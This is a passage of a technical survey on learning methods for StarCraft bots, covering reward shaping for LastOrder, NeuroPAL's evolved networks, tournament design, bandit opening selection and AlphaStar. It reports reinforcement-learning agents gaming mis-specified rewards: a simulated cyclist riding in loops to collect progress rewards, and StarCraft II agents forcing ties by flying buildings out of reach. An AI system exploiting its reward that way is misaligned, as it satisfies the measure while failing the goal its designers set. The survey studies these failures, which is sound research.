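Brood War produces experience much more slowly than Atari games. At normal speed, 500 parallel games supply 50 ten-second steps a second, while the Atari actors supplied about 12,500. Even at ten times normal speed, LastOrder would have had one twenty-fifth as much data per second. Many Atari games also award points throughout play, so the Atari scores are weak evidence of how well Ape-X copes with a single reward at the end.

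### Rewarding a narrow defeat

Xu and colleagues replaced the plain result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a final reward calculated from the players' in-game scores:

r = γᵀ · (own score − enemy score) / max(own score, enemy score)

The factor γᵀ shrinks the reward as the number of steps in the game, T, grows. Suppose the enemy finishes with 50,000 points and LastOrder loses:

| LastOrder's score | New reward before discounting | Plain result |
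|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | (40,000 − 50,000) / 50,000 = −0.2 | −1 |
| 10,000 | (10,000 − 50,000) / 50,000 = −0.8 | −1 |

The reward is as sparse as before, arriving once per game, but it is more informative because it distinguishes a narrow defeat from a heavy one. This matters most at the start of training. If an untrained network wins one game in 1,000, a batch of 500 games contains no wins 61 percent of the time. Apart from discounting, a reward based only on winning or losing would then be the same for every game in the batch, so it would not distinguish better-played defeats from worse ones.

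Xu and colleagues tested this against Ximp, a Protoss bot. With the plain result as the reward, LastOrder's win rate stayed near 0 percent. This is strong evidence that the plain result gave LastOrder too little information to learn to beat Ximp. But the test covers only one opponent, and it does not show whether this score formula was better than other ways of giving more feedback.

### When extra rewards are safe

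A more informative reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect those rewards repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some known failures of this kind to how the extra rewards were constructed. They proved that a designer can add a reward F to the original reward without changing which policies are optimal, if F has the form

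F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. If γ = 1, a cyclist who returns to the same place therefore gains nothing overall from the loop.

The proof depends on most of the terms cancelling. Over a game of T steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

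Σₜ γᵗ · (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of every game, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot affect the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. This also holds under fog of war. Φ can use facts hidden from the agent during play, because the terms cancel regardless of what the agent sees.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that adding a potential-based reward does not change which policy is optimal. Any other added reward may make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the particular problem, though the theorem does not prove that every such reward causes harm.

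LastOrder's reward does not meet the condition. F, the new reward minus the plain result, is zero until the game ends. It is then −0.2 − (−1) = 0.8 for the narrow defeat and −0.8 − (−1) = 0.2 for the heavy one. If we ignore discounting for now, a potential-based F would add up to −Φ(s₀) in every game from the same starting position, so it could not add up to 0.8 in one game and 0.2 in another.

Letting the potential change over time would not help. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to such potentials in 2012, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* explain, but the sum would still have to depend only on the start. LastOrder's reward is also not a rescaled version of the plain result, because rescaling would give both defeats the same value.

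LastOrder therefore learned to pursue a different objective, and the best policy for that objective may not be the one that wins most often. An invented example shows how the two can differ:

| | Games won | Reward for a win | Reward for a loss | Average new reward | Average plain result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 55% | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| Plan B | 45% | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.12 | −0.10 |

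Plan A wins more games, but plan B gets a higher reward under the new formula because it wins by more and loses by less. The formula also has no term for winning. If a bot won with 20,000 points to its opponent's 25,000, for example by destroying the richer opponent's base in a surprise attack, its reward would be −0.2, the same as for the narrow defeat above.

Discounting creates another problem because it shrinks the penalty for losing late. Suppose LastOrder is behind after ten minutes, and a win is worth +0.8 and a loss −0.8. An immediate attack has a 30 percent chance of winning and otherwise loses the game, so its average reward is −0.32. Defending has only a 10 percent chance of winning, but the game lasts another 20 minutes. At γ = 0.99 per ten-second step, the average reward for defending is (0.1 − 0.9) × 0.8 × 0.30 = −0.19. Training should therefore favor defending, although attacking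 is three times as likely to win. Discounting a plain result of +1 or −1 would create the same bias, so the scores are not the cause.

A designer who wanted the guarantee could have kept the plain result and used the relative score difference as the potential. Suppose this difference starts at 0, rises to 0.1 and then falls to −0.1, and the potential is 0 when the game ends. With γ = 1, the extra rewards are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, which add up to zero. The agent would get feedback during the game, and a loss would still subtract a full point from its total reward.

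The guarantee covers only which policies are optimal, not how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the extra rewards lead to the same updates as starting the learner with Q-values based on the potential. If the current score is a poor guide to who will win, the learner starts with poor guesses that it has to correct. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have done without the guarantee, using simpler rewards that may change the optimal policy.

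A reward with a slightly wrong objective was much more useful to LastOrder than a correct one that led to no wins. Xu and colleagues measured success by games won, so the score formula could not inflate the published win rates. Once the bot was winning regularly, they could have continued training it on the game's result alone to see whether the changed objective was making it lose games.

### Why removing the LSTM did little harm

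When Xu and colleagues removed the LSTM, LastOrder's win rate fell only slightly against the two Protoss bots they used for the test. The input features still included a running record of enemy buildings, which reveal much of an opponent's plan, so the LSTM had less to add. The result therefore does not show that memory is unimportant.

*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015), which introduced the combination of an LSTM and deep Q-learning that LastOrder later adopted, reported a similar result. One test hid the whole screen of the game Pong at random half the time. An LSTM network that received one screen at a time learned to play well, but so did an ordinary network that received the last ten screens at once. When both networks had access to the same history, the LSTM had no consistent advantage in learning.

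Hausknecht and Stone trained networks with and without an LSTM on nine unmodified Atari games, then hid some of the screens during testing. Both types did worse, but the LSTM network kept more of its original score. A comparable test in Brood War would be to train LastOrder normally and then match it against opponents that kill its scouts early.

The choice of opponents may also explain the small effect. If a bot follows the same plan in most of its games, the network can learn a good response during training and does not need to identify the plan in each game. The fog still hides the enemy's army, but the network can predict fairly well what is there. An opponent that chose secretly between two very different plans would test memory better.

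Facebook's researchers did the reverse with CherryPi. They kept the LSTM but removed remembered units from the input, and also found little difference. Neither team reported the result of removing both kinds of memory, which would show how much memory helps overall.

### From familiar opponents to a contest

Xu and colleagues trained LastOrder against the bots from the 2017 AIIDE contest. It won 83 percent of about 8,000 test games against 28 bots, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. It lost heavily to two of them, Iron (Terran) and PurpleWave (Protoss).

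The 83 percent win rate is good evidence that a network can learn effective macro decisions from a reward at the end of the game, at least when it is built on competent scripts. The test opponents were also the training opponents, so the win rate does not measure how well LastOrder copes with unfamiliar play. There is also no result for the same scripts with hand-written macro rules, so it is unclear how much of the 83 percent came from learning.

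The 2018 AIIDE contest was a harder test, with new and updated opponents. LastOrder came 11th out of 25. Xu and colleagues attributed this partly to having only four Terran opponents in training. With so few examples, a network can learn the habits of those four programs without learning what Terran armies have in common. The contest bot may also have trained against a smaller group than the 28 bots in the test, since *LastOrder and its macro model* gives the number of training opponents as 20.

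The network also did not learn during the contest. According to Bilibili AI Lab's page for the released code, LastOrder loads a pre-trained model in evaluation mode and runs without the learner. The network could react to new observations within a game, but its weights stayed the same even if a response kept failing against one opponent.

The contest result does not establish what caused the drop, because the 2018 opponents were different from those of 2017 and probably stronger, and a contest rank depends on the whole field. A fairer test of generalisation would have been to hold out some of the 2017 bots during training, as Facebook's researchers did for CherryPi. The organisers' slides, *AIIDE2019 StarcraftAICompetition* (2019), list LastOrder as withdrawn from the following year's contest.

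### Evolving a macro network

Another way to learn from whole games is to score complete policies and keep the best ones, without having to assign credit to individual decisions. *NeuroPAL* (O'Connor, Lee and Parker, 2025) used this approach to train a network for macro decisions in Brood War.

NeuroPAL uses NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that changes both the connections of a neural network and their weights. It starts with a population of networks, lets each one play, and creates the next generation from the more successful ones. NEAT groups networks with similar structures so that a new structure has time to improve before it competes with the whole population.

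The network plays Terran. Its input is 1,312 numbers that encode a 32-by-32-square picture of one part of the map and nine rows of game data, such as economic statistics. Each frame shows a different part of the map, and fogged squares have their own code. The paper describes no memory that combines these views. Of the 70 outputs, 56 stand for units and upgrades, 12 for commands such as scouting, attacking or defending, and two for a position on the map. Code adapted from the bot Steamhammer carries out its decisions.

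A network's score varies a lot from game to game. NeuroPAL therefore alternates cheap and careful evaluations. For 15 generations, it scores each network on the average of ten games. In the 16th, it uses 50 games, which cuts the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. The careful score then adjusts the cheap scores that follow:

adjusted score = score now × (own last careful score / best last careful score)

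For example, if a network scores 8,000 now and its last careful score was three quarters of the best, its adjusted score is 6,000. This makes a few lucky games less likely to put a weak network ahead.

Like LastOrder, NeuroPAL does not train on the plain result. Its score for a game is

10 · B_c + 100 · (U_k + W) + 1,000 · (B_k + U_p) + 500 · A_A / A_T

Here B_c counts the buildings that the network puts up, and B_k counts the enemy buildings that it destroys. U_k counts its kills among the enemy's army units, U_p measures its own production of army units, and W is a value for winning. The last term rewards having a large share of all possible actions available, to encourage investment in technology that is useful only later.

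O'Connor and colleagues do not give the value of W, but the weights could easily favour production over winning. Suppose U_p counts the units produced. A network that makes 40 army units, kills five enemies and loses gets 40,500 points from the middle two terms. One that makes 15 units, kills 15 enemies, destroys ten buildings and wins gets 26,500 plus 100 · W. The second network would score higher only if W were more than 140. The theorem on potential-based rewards does not apply here, because the points for production remain in the total at the end of the game.

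All the games took place on one map, Benzene, against the game's built-in AI, which also played Terran. This removed most of the uncertainty about the opponent's faction and strategy. The paper reports scores but no win rates, so readers cannot tell how often NeuroPAL beat the built-in AI or how its strength compares with LastOrder's.

The evolved networks sometimes built Barracks, which produce Terran soldiers, next to the enemy base. Human players do this to attack early. The networks also came to group Supply Depots into defensive walls. O'Connor and colleagues show both behaviours in screenshots but do not report how often they occurred or whether they led to more wins.

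The paper's main claim is that NeuroPAL reached competitive play in about half the training time of NEAT alone, with useful behaviour appearing within 20,000 evaluations instead of 40,000 or more. However, the saving reported in the caption of its learning graph is only 20 percent. That graph compares ten NeuroPAL runs with a single NEAT run.

A 20 percent cut in evaluations may not reduce the number of games played. If an evaluation means scoring one network, NeuroPAL plays an average of (15 × 10 + 50) / 16 = 12.5 games per evaluation. If plain NEAT always plays ten, NeuroPAL with 20 percent fewer evaluations still plays 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 games for every ten that NEAT plays. Halving the evaluations would save 37.5 percent of the games.

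## Tournaments, faction match-ups and learning between games

Many hand-written bots learn between games by saving the result of every game, and they may choose a different opening the next time they play the same opponent. LastOrder's network did not learn during the 2018 AIIDE contest.

### How the contests work

Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* describes the main contests up to 2015. At the first AIIDE contest, in 2010, the organisers started every game by hand on two laptops, and bots could not keep records between games. Since 2011 the contest has consisted only of full games under fog of war, and entrants must let the organisers publish their source code.

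Since 2012, each bot has had one folder to read from and another to write to. In each round, every pair of bots plays one game on the same map. The tournament software copies everything a bot wrote into its read folder only after the round ends, so no bot gains an advantage from the order of the games.

The organisers of the CIG competition kept their maps secret, so programmers could not prepare for them. SSCAIT, the student tournament, began in 2011 with 50 entrants from a university course in Bratislava and later opened to everyone.

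| Contest | Games per pair of bots | Maps | Learning files |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIDE | 30 in 2011, 90 in 2015, 290 in 2023 | Ten, announced in advance | Since 2012 |
| CIG | 90 in 2012, 60 in 2014 | Unannounced: six in 2012, 20 in 2014 | Fully working from 2014 |
| SSCAIT | One or two, then a knockout among the top bots | Drawn at random from a pool | Since 2014 |

AIIDE is a better test of learning between games than tournaments with only one or two games against each opponent, which give a bot almost nothing to learn from. It also ranks bots more precisely. In 2015 each bot played about 1,890 games, so a win rate near 88 percent had a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Even so, the top two bots, tscmoo with 88.5 percent and ZZZKBot with 87.8, were too close to rank reliably.

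The BASIL ladder runs games continuously and gives each bot an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A bot rated d points above its opponent should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, or 64 percent for a lead of 100 points. According to *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), a game that reaches 60 minutes goes to the side with the higher score for killing units and destroying buildings.

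The map can affect a bot's results as much as the opponent does. At AIIDE 2023, the Protoss bot Stardust lost all 29 of its games against PurpleWave, another Protoss bot, on the map Destination, but won 79 percent of their games on Longinus. A result from a single map, such as NeuroPAL's on Benzene, is therefore weak evidence of general strength.

### What changes between match-ups

The value of an opening depends heavily on the opponent's faction. Dark Templar, for example, are permanently cloaked Protoss soldiers. A Terran or Protoss player who has not prepared a detector cannot target them and may lose the game within a minute. A Zerg player starts the game with an Overlord, a slow flying detector, so the same attack is much less dangerous. A learner that pooled its results from all three match-ups would underrate Dark Templar against Terran and overrate them against Zerg.

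Scouting also varies by match-up. The Zerg player can send the first Overlord straight to the enemy base. The first Protoss soldiers, Zealots, cannot shoot at flying units, so the Overlord can watch a Protoss base for some time, while Terran Marines can shoot it down early. Terran players can later reveal any spot on the map for a few seconds with a scanner. Protoss players can build cloaked flying scouts called Observers, but only after several other buildings. An agent that plays all three factions therefore has to learn nine ways of gathering and using information.

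The contests also give bots uneven practice against the different factions. According to the organisers' slides, *AIIDE2019 StarcraftAICompetition*, no Zerg bots entered in 2013, but 13 of the 28 bots in 2017 were Zerg and only four were Terran. LastOrder's programmers partly blamed the shortage of Terran bots for their result.

In mirror games both sides have the same units, and execution can matter more than the choice of opening. At AIIDE 2023 the bot McRave, by then playing Zerg, used the same opening in every game against three other Zerg bots. It won 50 percent of its games against Steamhammer, 89 percent against Microwave and 99 percent against InfestedArtosis. Microwave tried dozens of openings against it and found none that worked well. Because McRave's opening never changed, differences in how well the bots carried out their plans probably explain much of the spread in its win rates.

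A player can also choose Random, which hides their faction until first contact. The opponent then has to begin with an opening that is tolerable against all three factions, but the Random player must master all three.

In 2015, UAlbertaBot, developed by Churchill's group at the University of Alberta, became the first bot to enter AIIDE as Random. The group had to rewrite nearly every module because the old code suited only Protoss. Churchill reports that the new version won more than half of its games against every other bot but came fourth. It won only two in three games against some of the weaker bots because one of its factions kept losing. The contest ranks bots by total wins, so a bot that narrowly beats every opponent can finish behind one that loses to a strong rival but wins nearly all its other games.

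### Why no opening is safe

The slides from 2019 describe the main strategic cycle, in which a rush (a very early attack) beats an expansion (an extra base), an expansion beats defence, and defence beats a rush. The rush arrives before the player who expanded has an army. Early defences stop the rush, but a player who builds them against an opponent who never attacks falls behind in income.

An invented example for a mirror match-up puts numbers on this. The table gives the chance that the player in the row wins:

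| | Against rush | Against economy | Against defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Economy | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Defence | 70% | 40% | 50% |

A player who always makes the same choice is easy to counter. Always rushing wins 30 percent of games against defence, always playing for the economy wins 20 percent against a rush, and always defending wins 40 percent against an economic opening.

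The player can avoid this by choosing at random with the right probabilities. Let r, e and d be the probabilities of rush, economy and defence. In the equilibrium, every opening wins equally often against this mix, and by symmetry the rate is 50 percent. Writing each entry as its distance from 50 gives three conditions:

- For the rush: 30e − 20d = 0
- For the economy: −30r + 10d = 0
- For defence: 20r − 10e = 0

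Together with r + e + d = 1, these give r = 1/6, e = 1/3 and d = 1/2. Defence has only a modest advantage over a rush, but the player should still defend half the time because the economic opening beats defence by just ten points.

The equilibrium mix wins 50 percent against any opponent who cannot see the choice. A scouting report can raise that. If the player learns the opponent's opening before having to commit, the best replies win

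1/6 × 70 + 1/3 × 80 + 1/2 × 60 = 68.3 percent,

so the report is worth 18.3 points. Now suppose the scout can tell only whether a rush is coming. If it is, the player defends and wins 70 percent. If not, the opponent has chosen the economy with probability 0.4 and defence with probability 0.6. The best reply is an economic opening, which wins 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56 percent. The average is 58.3 percent, so this partial report is worth 8.3 points, less than half as much.

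An opponent who knows the scout always succeeds would stop mixing and defend every time, which limits the player to 60 percent. In a real game the gain is usually even smaller, because the scout arrives after both players have spent money on their openings.

Whole bots can form such cycles. In the 2011 AIIDE contest, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30. The last result could be luck, since Aiur would win at least 19 games about one time in ten if the two bots were equally strong. Overmind, a Zerg bot that relied on Mutalisks, won the first AIIDE contest in 2010, but its team did not enter it again in 2011 because they had found that early rushes by any of the three factions beat it easily.

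The top ten bots in the 2017 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition formed a single cycle, according to slides from the competition. The first-place bot beat the second, which beat the tenth, and so on until the seventh beat the first. A lower-placed bot beat a higher-placed one in only four of these ten match-ups, and with 110 games per pair, a narrow margin could easily be due to chance. The organisers found no real cycle in 2019.

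### Choosing openings as a bandit problem

The drawback of the equilibrium mix in a contest is that a bot using it wins no more often against a predictable opponent than against a clever one. If an opponent always plays for the economy, the bot in the example could win 80 percent of its games by rushing, but it would still win only 50 percent with the mix. Bots therefore try to learn which of their openings works best against each opponent.

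Choosing an opening for each game is a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown odds. The bot can play the opening with the best record so far, or lose some games trying others that may prove better.

UAlbertaBot used a standard solution, UCB1, at AIIDE in 2012. Before each game, the bot computes a score for every opening i and plays the one with the highest:

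scoreᵢ = wᵢ / nᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of games with that opening, wᵢ is the number of wins among them, and n is the total number of games against this opponent. The first term is the opening's win rate. The second is a bonus for openings with few games, because their win rates are still uncertain.

Suppose a bot tries each of the three openings once. The rush wins and the other two lose. The scores then develop as follows, with ties going to the opening further left:

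| Game | Rush | Economy | Defence | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | Rush | Win |
| 5 | 2.18 | 1.67 | 1.67 | Rush | Loss |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.79 | 1.79 | Economy | Win |
| 7 | 1.76 | 1.84 | 1.89 | Defence | Loss |
| 8 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.39 | Economy | – |

Before game 6, the rush has the best record, with two wins in three games. The bot still tries the economic opening, because a single loss is little evidence of how well that opening works.

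A bandit algorithm avoids most of the trouble with sparse reward because it makes one choice per game and gets one result. It needs no discounting and does not have to assign credit among several hundred decisions. It can also start learning after a handful of games, whereas CherryPi's network needed millions.

The results are noisy, however, because they also depend on everything that happens after the opening. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference in win rate takes nearly 400 games with each opening, more than any AIIDE contest has provided. A 30-point difference, such as 80 against 50 percent, takes about 40. Bandit algorithms can therefore find strong counters during a contest but cannot reliably choose between similar openings.

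Exploring weaker openings also loses games. Against the opponent who always plays for the economy, rushes win 80 percent of games, economic openings 50 percent and defences 40 percent. If the results match these rates, UCB1 will choose roughly 57 rushes, 19 economic openings and 14 defences over 90 games. The bot will win about 67 percent of those games, 13 percentage points less than if it had rushed every time.

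UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60 percent at the start of the 2012 contest to 68.6 percent at the end. But two of its three strategies were badly implemented, and the bandit algorithm choosing among them took many games to settle on the third, a Zealot rush, which was the best. Churchill calculates that the bot would have finished second instead of third if it had rushed in every game. The win rate of Aiur, another Protoss bot, rose from 50 to 58.5 percent in 2013, and it also finished third.

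Exploration is harder when a bot has many openings to choose from. Microwave's saved records from AIIDE 2023 cover its last 200 games against BananaBrain, the tournament winner. Microwave used 60 different openings in those games, most of them only a few times, and won 4 percent overall. If none of the available openings works, a bandit algorithm will keep losing whichever one it selects.

UCB1 also assumes that each opening's chance of winning stays the same, which is false when the opponent is learning too. In 2023 the Terran bot Dragon learned that a late attack with its workers beat Steamhammer. Steamhammer stopped the attack by changing openings, and Dragon then searched for a weakness in the new ones. One remedy is to discount or discard old results. In 2019 Steamhammer kept only the last 100 games against each opponent and gave older ones less weight, as *AIIDE 2019 what Steamhammer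 learned* explains. It also came with records of games played before the contest, so it already had data on familiar bots.

Learning between games doesn't help the bot adapt during a game. The bandit chooses a strategy before the bot has seen anything, so if an opponent secretly alternates between a rush and an economic opening, the bandit averages the results against both. To respond to what a scout finds, the bot needs other rules or a network such as CherryPi's.

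### Taking openings from human games

The bandit also cannot create new openings. Programmers usually write the openings by hand, but Krištofík and Hanková (2025), in *StarCraft strategy learning refinement using replay snapshotting*, took them from STARDATA, the collection of human games that researchers also used to train the defogger. Their technique, replay snapshotting, records selected features at important checkpoints in a game. The sequence of snapshots shows how a strategy develops, which a single label for the whole game would not show.

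Learning strategies from recorded games avoids the problem of sparse rewards, because the recordings show what skilled players did. But those strategies may not suit a bot. A human plan may depend on careful control of a few units or a well-timed response to scouting, and a bot that cannot do either may do better with a simpler plan.

Krištofík and Hanková tested the extracted strategies by building an agent that plays them on BASIL. It consistently reached rank C and won 56 percent of its games, which is equivalent to a rating about 42 points above an average opponent's and a significant improvement on their earlier approaches. The win rate depends on the whole agent, including its control of units, so it shows that strategies from human games can work in a bot of moderate strength, but not that they are better than hand-written ones.

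### The winners and their methods

Hand-written bots have won most of the contests in which the winner's method is known. SAIDA, the 2018 winner, was hand-coded. Its Samsung programmers were also working on a version with reinforcement learning, but it was not ready in time, according to MIT Technology Review. The two bots that finished behind SAIDA used machine learning. They were CherryPi and a Chinese entry that its team built in six weeks from existing code.

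Locutus, a Protoss bot, won in 2019 with 90.2 percent of its games, just ahead of PurpleWave with 88.9 percent. No other bot reached 70 percent. Locutus began as a modified copy of Steamhammer, which descends from UAlbertaBot. Its programmer could build on years of other people's work because entrants must publish their code. That rule also led to so many slightly altered copies of Locutus in the 2018 contests that he restricted the use of his next bot, Stardust. According to the project page, *Stardust*, nobody may enter a modified copy in a contest without his written consent.

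Stardust also plays Protoss. It analyses the terrain and simulates battles before fighting them, a technique that UAlbertaBot introduced in 2012. Before then, UAlbertaBot waited until it had a set number of Zealots, then attacked and never retreated. With the simulator, it attacked when it predicted a win and retreated otherwise. This kind of simulation needs no training, but under fog of war it can include only the enemy units that the bot has observed or inferred.

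At AIIDE in 2021, Stardust won 95.6 percent of its 1,350 games, and BananaBrain, another Protoss bot, came second with 79.7 percent. In the results table of *AIIDE 2023*, BananaBrain is first with 84.5 percent, Stardust second with 83.4 and PurpleWave third with 57.7. Stardust won 52 percent of its games against BananaBrain that year, so BananaBrain came first by doing better against the other bots. Each bot played 2,320 games, which makes their 1.1-point gap about one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

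Steamhammer, playing Random, came sixth of 11 at AIIDE in 2025 and won 49 percent of its games, according to *tournament history*, a list of its results. The contest continued in 2026, and AIIDE's *call for starcraft ai competition* lists scripting, planning and opponent modelling among the techniques the contest is meant to encourage. In October 2026, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) still listed Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain as the top human-written bots, well ahead of those written by language models.

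Scott (2026), in *Steamhammer*, reports that in the same month his bot had a BASIL rating of 2929 when it played Zerg, its strongest faction, and 2806 when it played Random. The 123-point gap means the Zerg version should win about 67 percent of games against the Random version. Hiding the bot's faction from its opponent evidently does not make up for having to play the two weaker factions as well.

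### Why scripted bots stayed ahead

One explanation is that the learning methods were not good enough. CherryPi's programmers had millions of training games and LastOrder's had 1,000 machines, yet both bots left most detailed decisions to scripts and still lost to hand-written bots. A network needs many defeats to learn that a build order fails against a new opponent, while a programmer can often see the cause after watching one and write a rule to prevent it.

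The other explanation is that too few people tried, with too little computing power. The number of entrants at AIIDE fell from 28 in 2017 to 11 in 2025. Most were small projects, and the contest machines had little capacity for large neural networks. In 2015, all the games ran on 12 virtual machines with Windows XP. DeepMind, the company best known for systems that learn to play games, put its effort and money into the sequel, StarCraft II.

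The contest results cannot settle the matter, because no learning bot in them had resources on the scale that DeepMind devoted to StarCraft II. They do support the narrower conclusion that a small team preparing for a known kind of contest could win with fewer resources by writing rules and adding a simple bandit.

A bot released in 2026 could provide a better test. *Pluto* describes a single neural network that learned by self-play, training against versions of itself. It plays all three factions and makes macro and micro decisions about four times a second, with no scripted play. It needs an Nvidia graphics card, which many contest machines have lacked. Even Pluto chooses its opening with a bandit that counts wins and losses against each opponent, presumably because a trained network with fixed weights would repeat a losing opening. The project page gives no contest results or rating, so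 its strength relative to Stardust is unknown.

Writing scripts has become easier. Scott reports that the latest version of Steamhammer plays better, but its rating as a Random player fell because its opponents on BASIL had improved rapidly in recent months. He suspects that the opponents' programmers are using AI to write code.

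## AlphaStar and later self-play agents in related games

DeepMind's AlphaStar was the largest attempt to learn a whole StarCraft game, from the build order down to the control of single units. It played the sequel, StarCraft II, which has the same three factions, fog of war and economy as Brood War, but different units and maps. AlphaStar reached the highest league of human players in 2019.

### Why large-scale work moved to the sequel

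*StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Ewalds et al., 2017) introduced software from DeepMind and Blizzard for training agents on StarCraft II. Brood War researchers had depended on BWAPI, which volunteers maintained, but Blizzard itself supported the StarCraft II interface and supplied a Linux version of the game without graphics for large computing clusters. On a single thread, with the agent acting every eight frames, a full-size map ran at 200 to 700 frames a second, or 12.5 to about 44 times the game's "normal" speed of 16 frames a second.

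Blizzard could also release large numbers of anonymised StarCraft II games from its online ladder, whereas there was no central, standard way to collect Brood War replays. The 2017 experiments already used 800,000 of these ladder games, about 12 times as many games as STARDATA contains.

The standard interface resembles a human player's view. It gives the agent a coarse overview of the map and a detailed picture of the area under its camera, both as grids of features such as unit type, health and visibility. A separate raw interface lists all visible units at once, as BWAPI does.

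### Two rewards and no wins

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues then tried to train an agent to play the full game with an actor-critic method. The agent played Terran against the easiest built-in AI, also Terran, on one map. Games that reached 30 minutes counted as ties. It made about three decisions a second, or up to 5,040 in a game. They tried 100 settings for each of three networks, and each run lasted 600 million decisions, enough for at least 119,000 games.

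"StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning" (2017) compared two rewards. The first was the result of the game, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second was the change at each step in Blizzard's in-game score, which adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings.

No agent won a game. The best agent trained on the game's result learned to force a tie by lifting its buildings off the ground, which Terrans can do, and keeping them out of the enemy's reach until time ran out. A tie is better than a loss, and this trick is far easier to find than the long series of steps that leads to a win. Most agents trained on the score kept their first workers mining and built nothing.

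The changes in score add up to the final score minus the starting score, so this reward measures how rich the agent ends up and has no term for beating an opponent. Training a worker does not change the score at first and raises it only later, while disturbing the workers already mining lowers the agent's income at once. Although the score gave frequent feedback, the agents mostly learned to avoid disturbing the workers.

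Memory didn't help either. The agent that learned to escape had no LSTM, and remembering the enemy's army is of little use to an agent that cannot build its own.

Agents struggled with production even in BuildMarines, a simpler task with no enemy. The agent had to train workers, build supply depots and barracks, and then produce Marines, which earned the reward. A novice human averaged 138 points. The best trained network averaged 6, while the best of many untrained random networks averaged 8.

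### How AlphaStar handles the fog

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the agent receives an overview map and a list of the units it can see. When enemy buildings go back into the fog, the game supplies a snapshot of how they last looked. Enemy units in the fog disappear from the list, so the network has to retain information about them in its LSTM layers. LastOrder similarly stored buildings in its input and relied on learned memory for the rest.

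Unlike CherryPi's network, AlphaStar can send any unit anywhere, so it can learn when scouting is worthwhile. The paper does not measure how well AlphaStar scouts. It also does not test the agent without its LSTM, so the contribution of memory is unknown.

The paper does measure the effect of another aid, a value function that predicts the result of the game from both players' observations. Like COMA's critic, it is used only in training, to evaluate the agent's decisions. The policy never receives the opponent's observations.

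In an invented example, the opponent has a strong hidden army in half of all games, and the agent wins 10 percent of those games and 90 percent of the others. A value function that receives only the agent's information predicts a 50 percent chance of winning every time, with an expected squared error of 0.25. One that receives both sides' information predicts 10 or 90 percent, which reduces the error to 0.09. The agent then needs only about 36 percent as many games to measure the effect of a decision equally well.

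AlphaStar's value function takes both the agent's own history and the opponent's observations as input. This avoids a problem with COMA's critic, which used only the true state and so can mislead agents that act on their histories.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of including the opponent's observations in the value function by training agents against ten fixed opponents in Protoss mirror games on one map. The agent won 82 percent of its games on average when the value function included these observations and 22 percent when it did not. The memory aids for CherryPi and LastOrder had a much smaller effect. The 60-point difference reflects how much hidden information degrades the training signal, but it is weak evidence of how well the trained agent infers what the fog hides.

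### Human games as a guide through sparse reward

AlphaStar's main reward is the result of the game, with no discount. Agents trained on the same reward in 2017 learned to fly their buildings. Unlike those agents, AlphaStar first learns from human games.

AlphaStar's network first learned to predict the actions of human players in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22 percent. For each game, Vinyals and colleagues extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z, which consists of the first 20 buildings and units and a record of which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The network learned to play both with and without z as an input. It then trained further on 16,000 wins by very strong players.

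Reinforcement learning then improved this network, with two links to human play:

- A penalty applies whenever the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the imitation network.
- In some games the agent receives a z from a random human game, plus extra reward for following it. One part of this reward depends on the edit distance between the two build orders, which counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. Another compares the sets of things that each player made.

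Rewarding the agent for following a sampled human strategy is meant to keep it exploring. An agent that has learned to win with ground troops will lose more games when it first builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them, so a reward for winning alone discourages it from building them. If the sampled strategy includes aircraft, the agent is rewarded for building them and has a chance to learn how to use them.

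Extra reward for copying humans could lead the agent to imitate them even when doing so made it less likely to win. To limit this effect, training used each type of extra reward only 25 percent of the time. In its final games against humans, the agent had no z to follow and chose its own strategy.

The table gives Elo ratings from tests by Vinyals and colleagues. A bot that never acts is rated 0, and a lead of 400 points means winning roughly 84 percent of games. Each of the last two rows adds to the row above it.

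| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Plus the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| Plus sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

The built-in AI rated 418 at its "very easy" level and 603 at "elite". Without human games, AlphaStar's method produced an agent weaker than the "very easy" AI. When training started from an agent that imitated human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Most of the gain came when the agent also had to stay close to human play throughout training.

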